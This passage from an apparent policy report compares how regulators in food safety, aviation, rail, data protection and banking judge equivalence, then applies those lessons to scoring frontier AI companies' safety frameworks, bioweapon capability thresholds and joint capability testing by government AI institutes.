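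The *Guideline for Countries on the Food Safety and Inspection Service's Equivalence Process* (2016) gives an example of different methods that protect equally. American beef plants control dangerous strains of *E. coli* with antimicrobial treatments and hygienic handling of the carcass. Some other countries ban the treatments, so their plants rely on stricter hygiene, extra controls and a lot of sampling. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects American meat, accepted this approach because the foreign authorities showed, with test results they keep sending, that the beef was free of the bacteria at the end of production. Both sides could look for the same bacteria at the same point, so they did not have to agree on which method was better in principle.

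Before it recognises a country, FSIS reviews the country's answers to a long questionnaire and then sends auditors to government offices, slaughterhouses and laboratories. After recognition, under FSIS's *Verifying the Ongoing Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems*, the country updates its answers and reports its test results every year, auditors return at least once every three years, and border inspectors check every shipment. When the United States changes its own rules, FSIS considers whether its earlier findings still hold.

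If the evidence raises doubts or the country fails to supply enough information, FSIS can test more shipments, bar particular plants or products, or stop the country's exports altogether.

The US agriculture department's inspector general reported in *Evaluation of Food Safety and Inspection Service's Equivalency Assessments of Exporting Countries* that FSIS did not audit recognised countries as consistently as its own policy required. Recognition is rare. Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, count only 36 decisions to grant it since 1995. They think this is mainly because trade rules put the burden of proof on the exporter, which in effect gives importers a right to refuse until the exporter has made its case. Regulators who don't trust each other use that right often. Putting the burden on the candidate regime protects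 the public, but it also means that some equally safe regimes will fail.

Lawyers also disagree about what an exporter must prove when the importer's own measures fall short of the level of protection it has chosen. The exporter might have to meet T_h, the most risk the importer tolerates, or only R_h(A), the risk that the importer's own regime leaves. One reading of a WTO ruling on Australia's restrictions on imported salmon would let a country reject food that was as safe as its own. Delev and Greaves Siew find it more persuasive that an exporter need only match the importer's actual protection, because importers could otherwise set a level nobody reaches and use it to keep out competitors. The first WTO case about an equivalence regime, on Chinese poultry, might have helped, but Regan (2012) complains that the litigation never reached the novel questions. The EU's AI Office could face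 the same problem if a company that had not signed the code protected people as well as a signatory did, and neither satisfied the AI Act.

### Aviation: making up for a departure from a rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve an aircraft design that breaks a safety rule if it finds that the design provides an "equivalent level of safety". Under the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), the manufacturer has to request the finding, identify "compensating factors" and supply the data. The design has to be as safe as the rule was meant to make it, so FAA staff have to work out what the rule is for. The agency has used such findings to accept green pictograms of a running figure in place of red "EXIT" signs. The rule was meant to help passengers find the door, which a pictogram can also do.

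FAA staff write a public memorandum identifying the rule and the feature that departs from it, describing what makes up for the departure (a design change, an operating limit or extra equipment), and explaining why the result is as safe as the rule was meant to make it. An office other than the one handling the application must approve the memorandum. The memorandum also records what the operator must maintain for the finding to stay valid, and the FAA can reopen the underlying file if a new issue comes up.

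These comparisons all assume that a rule already addresses the hazard. When a design is so novel that no existing rule covers it adequately, the FAA writes a "special condition", a new requirement for that aircraft alone. Much of frontier AI would probably also lack an adequate rule, and an assessor can't judge whether a substitute serves a rule's purpose until someone has written the rule.

Aviation regulators also rely on each other's reviews, since dozens of them would otherwise have to examine every airliner from scratch. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on this since May 2011. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) quotes remarks to the European Parliament by Patrick Ky, head of the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, who said the agreement had led EASA to become less and less involved in projects that the FAA had approved.

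The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of one regulator relying on another's approval. A single faulty sensor could make the aircraft's flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. The American regulator, the FAA, had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and its European counterpart, EASA, relied largely on the FAA's approval when it accepted the aircraft in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one flaw defeats several safeguards, or several regimes, at once.

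EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did, and made its own assessment, with its own flight tests and simulator sessions. EASA says this took around 20 experts around 20 months. The FAA published its final approval of the modified aircraft in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021. EASA required largely the same changes to the aircraft as the FAA, but it also let pilots disable a false stall warning and temporarily banned one type of high-precision landing.

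The two agencies therefore reached similar conclusions, but EASA's review was still worthwhile because their agreement was now evidence that the FAA's review was sound. Before the crashes, EASA's approval had added little to the FAA's, since EASA would probably have approved the aircraft even if the FAA's review had been flawed. However, the later review took 20 experts 20 months, which is a lot for one aircraft, and EASA knew where to look from the wreckage of two crashes.

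### Rail: at least as safe as a line that already runs

French law has a principle called GAME, "globally at least equivalent", which is closely related to the GAMAB principle ("globally at least as good") mentioned earlier. A 2017 decree applies GAME to metros, tramways and similar systems. Any new or modified system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones, taking account of experience and improvements in good practice. The official guide is *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), published by STRMTG, the state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport.

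The company behind a project has to make the safety case, and for larger projects an independent body evaluates it before the state gives approval. The company must follow any binding regulations. Beyond that, it can show that it complies with recognised standards, compare its system with an existing one, or analyse the risk of each possible accident directly. STRMTG treats comparison as the option when no suitable standard applies. If no comparable system is in service, the company has to analyse the risks directly.

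A company that chooses comparison must use a reference system that has run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. The reference must do a similar job in similar conditions, so metros are compared with metros and tramways with tramways. The company has to understand the reference system thoroughly, list every way the new system differs from it and deal with each difference. STRMTG adds that matching an unsatisfactory system is not enough to get a new one approved, so the test of equivalence also checks that the reference system is adequate. The standard also rises over time as good practice improves, whereas in the chains of comparison described earlier it could only fall.

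The word "globally" lets a company make up for a weakness in one component with a strength in another, or with stricter maintenance. STRMTG sets two limits on this. Better protection for individual pedestrians can't offset a higher risk of derailments, fires and other accidents that could kill many people at once. The company also can't count the lives it saves by getting people out of their cars, because allowing this would lower the safety of every future line. An AI developer that claimed the medical advances its model might bring offset the risk of an engineered pandemic would be making much the same argument.

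Two years without a serious accident is limited evidence that a system is safe. If serious accidents happen at random, it rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one and a half a year, which would be a terrible record for a tramway. Near misses help because there are more of them, but much of the evidence must come from the reference system's safety file and the standards it meets. STRMTG also doubts that numbers alone can show a whole transport system to be safe, because too many factors interact, though numbers may suit a single function such as the doors.

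The guide contains no procedure for withdrawing a finding. The principle applies again whenever the operator modifies the system, even slightly. But an unmodified line could fall behind newer ones without failing any test of equivalence.

### Data protection: two findings that a court struck down

Companies in the EU can send personal data freely to a country that the European Commission has found to protect it adequately. In October 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems that "adequate" means "essentially equivalent" to the protection people have within the EU. The other country may use different means, but they have to work in practice. The Commission has to examine the country's law and practice, justify its finding and check periodically that it still holds.

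The Commission had made such a finding about the United States in 2000. Under a scheme called Safe Harbour, American companies certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much data the US government was collecting from such companies, and Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers. The principles bound only the companies, which could set them aside for reasons of national security. The judges struck down the finding because the Commission had not established that American law limited the government's access to the data or gave Europeans a way to challenge it in court. They did not require proof that anyone had been harmed.

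A replacement, Privacy Shield, followed in 2016, with American assurances about surveillance and an ombudsperson to whom Europeans could complain. The court struck that down too, in the second Schrems judgment of July 2020. It found that American law did not limit the surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. The Commission made a third finding in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

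In 2000 the Commission assessed companies' promises, but the greater threat came from a government that those promises did not bind. An assessor comparing two AI developers' policies could make the same mistake if, for example, a government could order one of the developers to switch off its safeguards. The Privacy Shield finding did cover the government, but it gave too much weight to an official who had little power.

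Safe Harbour lasted fifteen years and ended only after a leak and a private citizen's complaint. The Commission had negotiated both Safe Harbour and its successor, Privacy Shield, with Washington, which probably made it harder for the Commission to find fault with them. The "essentially equivalent" standard has no numerical threshold, like "sufficiently" in OpenAI's framework. It still has force because affected people can complain and a court that took no part in the negotiations makes the final decision.

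### Banking: identical portfolios, different answers

Banks have to hold capital to absorb losses, and regulators let many large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much they need. A model that estimates less risk lets the bank hold less capital. A bank has to convince its supervisor that a model is sound before using it. But when two banks with approved models report different levels of risk, an outsider can't easily tell whether the difference comes from their assets or their models.

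The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, found a way to separate differences in banks' investments from differences in how their risk is measured. It asked a group of large banks to run their own models on the same hypothetical portfolios, so any difference in the results had to come from the models or from supervisors' instructions for using them. In the committee's January 2013 report on market risk, the capital required for the most diversified portfolio ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. The most cautious bank would have held roughly two and a half times as much capital as the least cautious one against the same investments.

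Some of that spread arose because supervisors had told certain banks to scale up their models' results. Much of the rest came from defensible choices, such as how many years of past prices to use. A second exercise later in 2013 found that the spread was generally wider for more complex investments.

In another study that year, the committee asked 32 banks to assess the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk, but they disagreed about how risky each one was. The differences could move a reported capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction, although most banks were within one point of the benchmark. Agreement on a ranking is therefore poor evidence of agreement on the amount of risk, which an equivalence margin requires.

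Such an exercise shows how much the models differ, but not which of them is right. The benchmark was only the participating banks' typical answer, and they could all have been too optimistic. For market risk, supervisors could also check the models against actual results. Under the rules of the time, a bank compared its forecast of a bad day's losses with its results over about 250 trading days. If the model was accurate, losses would be expected to exceed the forecast on two or three of those days. If losses exceeded it on ten or more, the supervisor presumed that the model was faulty, required more capital and could withdraw permission to use it. Even 250 results a year reveal little about the rare crash that could make a bank fail.

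In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Once the limit is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its capital requirement, can't fall below 72.5% of what the committee's standard formulas would give. This floor reduces the damage when a supervisor wrongly treats an optimistic model as equivalent to a cautious one, although the models can still give different results.

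### What frontier AI has to work with

These procedures relied, to different degrees, on an agreed hazard, a measurable level of protection, a history of accidents and a right to inspect. Of these, frontier AI comes closest to having an agreed hazard. Most developers accept that they should guard against AI-assisted biological attacks, so an assessor can at least ask two of them about the same danger. Developers agree less about cyberattacks, for which OpenAI has a threshold and Anthropic does not.

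AI assessors can measure some parts of a regime, such as how often attackers get past a classifier, but they have no equivalent of the beef inspector's *E. coli* test, whose result at the end of the process reflects the combined effect of every earlier step. Each developer could estimate its residual risk with its own model, but banks did that with far better data and their estimates still differed by a factor of two and a half. Developers who run different tests on the same AI model may also get different scores, even before anyone converts the scores into a level of risk.

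There is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, though incidents and near misses provide some evidence. The French rule about references would also be hard to apply, because developers revise their policies so often and a regime that had run unchanged for two years would address models that hardly anyone still used.

The EU's AI Office has inspection rights but few staff to use them. Anthropic's policy may one day require it to judge whether OpenAI is safer, but Anthropic has no right to inspect OpenAI.

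A regulator could therefore use something like the food procedure today for a single safeguard with a narrow purpose, such as protecting staff from phishing. A judgement about two whole regimes would be more like the Commission's findings about American privacy protections. It would rest on laws, promises and reported practice, so someone independent should be able to overturn it.

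## Comparing written safety frameworks

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's safety regime comes from its published safety framework, so comparisons often start there. An assessor can use a crosswalk, which maps each requirement in one document to its counterpart in another, or a rubric, which scores every document against the same criteria. The EU's gap analysis is a crosswalk with explanations. Both methods are cheap and need little or no help from the companies, but neither measures residual risk, so the assessor still has to argue from what a framework says to how much protection it gives.

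### Mapping one framework onto another

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled by the AI evaluation group METR, sorts the contents of twelve companies' frameworks into nine elements. The December 2025 version lists which frameworks contain each element and quotes the relevant passages. All twelve include safeguards for released models, for example, but only eight include conditions for halting development.

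Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have all nine elements. The quoted passages show that the list of elements leaves out a lot, so an assessor who looked only at the list might conclude that the six frameworks were equivalent, at least in outline.

Some safety frameworks require developers to strengthen safeguards once a model can help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic's framework at the time set this threshold at a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". These thresholds differ in at least four ways, though a crosswalk would put them in the same row and record a match.

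| | Anthropic (version 2.2) | OpenAI (version 2) | A model that could fall between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological | One that helps to build a radiological "dirty bomb" could cross only Anthropic's threshold |
| People helped | Those with a basic technical background, such as a science or engineering degree | Those with a basic *relevant* technical background | One that helps biology graduates but not engineers crosses OpenAI's and may not cross Anthropic's |
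| Task | Create or obtain the weapon, and deploy it | Create it | One that helps to make a pathogen but not to release it could cross only OpenAI's |
| Baseline | None stated in the threshold | Tools available in 2021 | One that adds little to what rivals already offer could cross OpenAI's, while the result under Anthropic's depends on the baseline its staff choose |

Neither threshold is stricter overall. Many models would probably cross both or neither, but an assessor can't learn that from the crosswalk and would have to check which thresholds particular models cross.

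*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. Under the standards, an organisation should set "risk criteria", the terms on which it will judge how much a risk matters, and consider how it will define and measure likelihood and consequences. The closest counterpart in most frameworks is the capability threshold. Treating the two as equivalent would confuse ability with risk, because a threshold describes what a model can do, usually without any estimate of how likely harm then becomes or how severe it would be.

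Ziosi and colleagues also warn about similar terms with different meanings. In the standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing a risk with the criteria to decide whether to act. In a company's framework, a "model evaluation" tests what a model can do, which is an earlier step.

The result of a crosswalk also depends on which document supplies its rows. Several companies run quick tests that trigger more thorough ones if the results are worrying. General risk standards rarely mention this practice, so a crosswalk built from the standards would have no row for it. A crosswalk built from the companies' frameworks would probably omit the standards' requirement for enough staff and money to manage risk, which most frameworks do not address explicitly. Similarly, an assessor who lists only the reference regime's requirements will have no row for the candidate's extra safeguards. Mapping in both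 directions avoids this error but takes longer.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

A rubric can distinguish between frameworks that contain the same elements. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, scored the same twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They adapted the criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The results below are from the third version, published in March 2026.

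The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds hazards, including new ones, and works out how they could cause harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and what thresholds follow from that.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards, security and monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

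A framework receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A zero means the framework does not mention the subject, and 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation or other reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company or regulator can dispute individual scores. Some criteria allow different methods. For example, a company can get full marks for rigorous testing by outsiders even if its own testing is weak.

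| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
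| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all peers | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The last row combines the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion, using the same weights. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 51%, nearly three times the median. It would reach 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy committees and audits from older industries, but good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

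The frameworks scored lowest on the quantities most needed to judge equivalence. No company defined its maximum acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. None set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

Some of these scores are for documents that are now out of date. The top score is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with a rewritten version in February 2026. OpenAI's score is for its April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's is for its September 2025 version, and xAI's is for its August 2025 version.

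### A second ranking

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, which include risk assessment, current harms and governance as well as safety frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators in each domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

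Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, each received a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

Five companies appear in both studies. The experts gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The earlier study by Stelling and colleagues ranked them in the same order, except that it placed Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind.

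The agreement between the two rankings is weaker evidence than it looks because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for this domain and evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own experts did the grading. If SaferAI had overlooked an important safeguard, both rankings could have the same flaw. The experts also judged some newer documents. For example, they credited Meta with provisions on loss of control, which was not listed among the hazards its earlier framework covered. Stelling and colleagues note that another project, AI Lab Watch, scored Google DeepMind far above Meta, at 20% to 5%. They attribute such differences to evidence beyond the frameworks, including safety research and reports on individual models.

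The two studies disagree on how good the frameworks are, even where they rank them in the same order. Anthropic's 34% would be a poor mark in most examinations, while a B- is respectable. As with the Basel Committee's banks, agreement on a ranking does not show how large the differences are.

### Equal averages, unequal protection

Two frameworks with the same average score may not give equal protection. Suppose one scores 100 for security and 0 for evaluation triggers, the rules for when a company must test a model, while another scores 50 on both. Many frameworks require the strongest security only after tests have shown that a model is dangerous. If the company with the first framework never runs the tests, it may never put its strongest security in place.

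The scores are not probabilities, but treating them as if they were shows the size of the effect. The first company would have a 0% chance of testing a dangerous model in time and, if it does, a 100% chance that its security stops a thief, so its overall chance of stopping the thief is zero. The second company would have a 50% chance for each, which gives 25%.

The same scores can also favour the first company. Suppose they describe two independent barriers that an attacker has to get past, such as a classifier and a monitoring team. A company with scores of 100 and 0 stops every attack. One with 50 and 50 stops half at the first barrier and half of the rest at the second, or 75% in all. An assessor therefore has to know how the safeguards depend on one another, which can't be learned from the average.

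xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16% overall, but xAI did better at identifying and analysing risks and worse at treating them, scoring 5% against NVIDIA's 14%. The equal totals are no reason to think that the two companies' safeguards protect people equally well.

One remedy is to set a minimum score for each essential criterion, so that high scores on other criteria cannot make up for a zero. This resembles the French rail rule that limits which risks a company may trade against each other. Minimum scores can be too strict, however, because a developer that serves only vetted customers might fail over a low score for classifiers it hardly needs.

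Another remedy is to report the parts separately. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric for governments' AI policies that keeps differences between categories visible. It also treats legal force separately, because a binding law and voluntary guidance may describe the same conduct but create different duties. The assessor then decides how to combine the parts, which is better than using an arbitrary formula.

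### Weights and raters

Stelling and colleagues chose their weights by judging how much each criterion matters. If they had left governance out and weighted the other three dimensions equally, OpenAI would have beaten Anthropic by about 33% to 29%, and G42 would have fallen from third place to fifth. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. There is no accident record from which to calculate governance's proper share of the total, though a quarter may well be right. An assessor can recalculate the ranking with several reasonable sets of weights and rely only on differences that hold under all of them. Anthropic would stay ahead of Cohere under any weighting, because it scored higher on all four dimensions.

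Raters can also disagree about the scores themselves. One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably removed careless errors, but it doesn't show that a separate team would have given the same scores, especially when the text is ambiguous. Moving one criterion of average weight from 25% to 50% raises a company's total by about 0.4 points, so three such changes would erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

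An appendix to the study has what appear to be earlier scores, in which Meta leads OpenAI on risk analysis by 30% to 25%. In the main results, OpenAI leads by 28% to 27%. The overall order of the twelve companies is the same in both sets of scores.

The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. A grade of C could mean that every expert gave a C, or that one gave an A and another an F. It would help if raters scored the documents independently before discussing them, then published how often their scores agreed.

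### Vague wording and broken commitments

Stelling and colleagues give lower scores to wording that leaves a company free to do nothing, such as "we may consider". Two companies changed their frameworks during the study. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped another, which was to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly with the example of a model that doubled the historical rate of AI progress, and it removed the number. Both companies lost points, although their staff may have kept working as before.

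Vague wording is therefore poor evidence of weak protection, but it also gives an assessor little reason to believe that the protection is strong. If the burden of proof is on the candidate, that is enough to withhold a finding of equivalence. Precise wording can hide weak protection, because a company can score well for defining a threshold clearly even if it has set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria test whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good.

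Comparing written frameworks can't show whether companies follow them, and companies don't always do so. xAI had committed to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its testing. Bengio and colleagues consider the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain, partly because outsiders have rarely checked whether companies comply and have no standard audit for doing so. They cite a study that found companies had kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

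The best wording may come from companies whose models are not the most dangerous. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading the field. Smaller developers may have found better practices, or they may make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to keep them.

Legal penalties could make written frameworks more reliable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. But a company that expects fines has a reason to promise less or to word its promises more vaguely.

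Companies can also withdraw a promise before they have to keep it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

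### What the raters say the scores are for

Stelling and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They chose practices they think companies should document publicly, so a company with good but unpublished practices deserves a low score for its framework. In their view, a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. They do not claim to have measured what happens inside the company.

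They distinguish two purposes a framework can serve. One is to help a company's own staff learn, for which flexible wording may be sensible while the science is immature. The other is to let outsiders hold the company to account, which requires specific commitments that they can check. They find that current frameworks suit the first purpose better. Their scores are meant to show companies what their peers have already promised and to reveal when a company weakens its commitments.

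None of these uses requires a framework that scores 34% to protect people better than one that scores 33%. The study goes a little further when it suggests that moving from the median to 51% could make companies substantially safer, but it states its assumption that better frameworks go with lower risk. That is plausible across the industry as a whole, but a higher score would still be weak evidence that one particular company is safer than another, because their models, users and safeguards may differ far more than their documents do.

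## Comparing evaluations and danger thresholds

A safety framework describes what a developer will do about a dangerous model, but the developer first has to recognize that a model is dangerous. Whether it does depends on where it sets its capability thresholds and how reliably its tests detect a model that has crossed them. An assessor can compare thresholds by reading them closely. Comparing tests takes more work but produces evidence about actual models.

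### Where three companies draw the line on biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have two thresholds that cover chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has one for existing types of weapon and one for novel types. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" levels, which may change when it rewrites its framework. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a "critical capability level" for severe harm and, since April, a lower "tracked" level.

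| Threshold | Who gets help | What they can then do | Severity | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Serious potential for catastrophe | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs | Design and deploy a new weapon without one of the few hundred leading specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 |
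| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic background in a relevant field | Create a known threat | None stated in the threshold | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model make a new or regulated one by itself | For an expert's new threat, comparable to the worst agents on the US government's list | None stated |
| Google, tracked | People with low to medium resources | Carry out an attack in one of Google's reference scenarios | Significant but not severe | No generative AI |
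| Google, critical | People with low to medium resources | Carry out an attack in one of Google's reference scenarios | Severe | No generative AI |

A model that could run an automated laboratory and produce a regulated pathogen without human intervention would cross OpenAI's Critical threshold, so OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified good enough safeguards. Because the pathogen is not new, the model would probably cross only Anthropic's lower threshold, for which Anthropic already has protections in place, so Anthropic could continue developing it.

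A model that helped a novice make enough poison gas to kill thirty people would reach OpenAI's High threshold if that threshold is read literally, because it covers any known chemical threat, although the framework as a whole is about harm to thousands. The model might also reach Google's tracked level. It would not reach either of Anthropic's thresholds, because thirty deaths are not a catastrophe in the policy's sense. Only Google's thresholds still cover a radiological "dirty bomb". Anthropic's no longer mention such weapons, and OpenAI treats them as a subject for research.

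It also matters whom a model helps. A model might be useless to beginners but able to replace a world-class virologist for a team with several million dollars. Such a model would cross Anthropic's higher threshold and probably OpenAI's Critical one. It would cross Google's only if Google considers that team's resources "medium".

Google's critical level is the only one of the six defined by expected harm, the quantity used to define equivalence. But testing a model cannot show whether it has reached that level, because expected harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack.

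Companies with identical thresholds could still treat the same model differently if they required different amounts of proof. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and later concluded that it had. Google uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before its next full assessment. An assessor therefore has to compare the evidence each company requires before it acts, as well as the wording of its thresholds.

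### Running two test suites on the same models

To compare two developers' tests, an assessor can do what the Basel Committee did with banks' risk models and give both the same things to measure. The assessor chooses a panel of AI models, runs both test suites on each one and records which models each suite flags as having reached the threshold. Five conditions have to be the same for both suites:

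- **Model version.** Developers often update a model without changing its name, and they may test it with or without its safeguards.
- **Tools.** A model that can run code or search the web can do more than one that can only write text.
- **Compute.** A model may fail a long task only because it ran out of time or space to reason.
- **Attempts.** Ten tries give a model more chances to succeed than one.
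- **Scoring rule.** This covers what counts as a success, who or what decides, and how the results combine into a score.

With these conditions fixed, any remaining disagreement should come from the questions or the cut-off scores. But each developer's own choices about all five conditions are part of its safety regime, so the assessor should run the suites again with each developer's usual settings. Two suites that agree under shared conditions might disagree in practice because one developer gives its models better tools.

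If the assessor knows which models on the panel are actually dangerous, two figures describe how well a suite works:

miss rate = dangerous models not flagged ÷ all dangerous models

false-alarm rate = harmless models flagged ÷ all harmless models

A miss can leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, while a false alarm wastes the developer's time and money. Lowering the cut-off score reduces misses but usually causes more false alarms. An assessor judging protection should care most about misses, but also needs the false alarm rate, because a suite that flagged every model would never miss a dangerous one.

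Finding out which models are dangerous is harder than running the suites. Trials that compare how novices do at a task with and without a model's help can provide good evidence, but they are slow and expensive. An assessor might instead rely on experts or a much more thorough set of tests. Without a standard of this kind, the assessor can learn only whether the suites agree with each other, as with the banks' risk models.

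Suppose two evaluation suites, A and B, agree on 18 of 20 models. Both flag six that are clearly above the danger threshold and pass twelve that are well below it. The other two are close to the threshold, and only suite A flags them.

| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| If both borderline models are dangerous | Misses 0 of 8 dangerous models | Misses 2 of 8 (25%) |
| If both are harmless | Raises 2 false alarms on 14 harmless models (14%) | Raises no false alarms |

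The suites agree 90% of the time in either case, but even a crude rule, such as flagging every model released after a certain date, might have sorted the 18 easy cases correctly. If the borderline models are dangerous, suite B has missed every model that was difficult to classify. Its overall miss rate then depends heavily on how many obviously dangerous models the assessor included. Adding 42 more would reduce it from 25% to 4% without improving the suite.

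Borderline cases deserve the most attention because a developer's newest model is likely to be one. Abilities often improve gradually, so if a developer's last model tested below the threshold, the next may well be near it.

Two borderline models, however, are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if the suites disagree on both, the true rate of disagreement on such models could be as low as 22% (95% confidence limit). To show that the rate was below 5%, an assessor would have to test 59 borderline models and find no disagreements. There are probably fewer than 59 available, though the assessor could create more by using versions saved during training or by giving the same model different tools. These variants would share many strengths and weaknesses, so 59 of them would provide much less evidence than 59 unrelated models.

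### When institutes run the same test

Government institutes have tried a simpler exercise: having different teams run the same test on the same model. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples.

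The American team measured 96.4% accuracy and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the difference to how much reasoning they allowed the model and how their software extracted its final answers. After they corrected for this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. The test setup had caused almost two thirds of the errors Singapore originally recorded.

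The network's second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). British, Australian and EU testers gave two open models, labelled E and F, the same hacking puzzles under the same baseline settings, then varied one setting at a time.

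The choice of benchmark affected the results more than any other factor tested. In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the tasks in the Intercode benchmark and 10.5% of those in the harder Cybench. Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Model E did better on both, but a rule that flagged any model scoring above 50% would have flagged both models on Intercode and neither on Cybench.

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, from 0.55 to 1.15 reduced Model E's average Intercode score by about 39% but affected Model F much less. Seah and colleagues suggest that F's other settings limited its randomness. Testing two models at the same temperature may therefore be unfair to one of them, because that temperature may suit the other much better.

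Each model attempted every task ten times. Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model F did so for 45. An assessor who allowed only one attempt could have reached a different conclusion on roughly half the tasks by repeating the test. The results became less uncertain over the first five attempts, but further attempts helped little.

Some of the tasks were faulty. The instructions for one referred to "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another task on every attempt, probably because the test environment could not reach a website that opened normally in a browser. An automated scan found internet-access problems in almost all of the roughly 40 hard Intercode tasks but very few of the easy ones. Some tasks may have seemed hard only because the environment lacked something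 the model needed. If another institute had run them with a working connection, the same models might have looked more dangerous.

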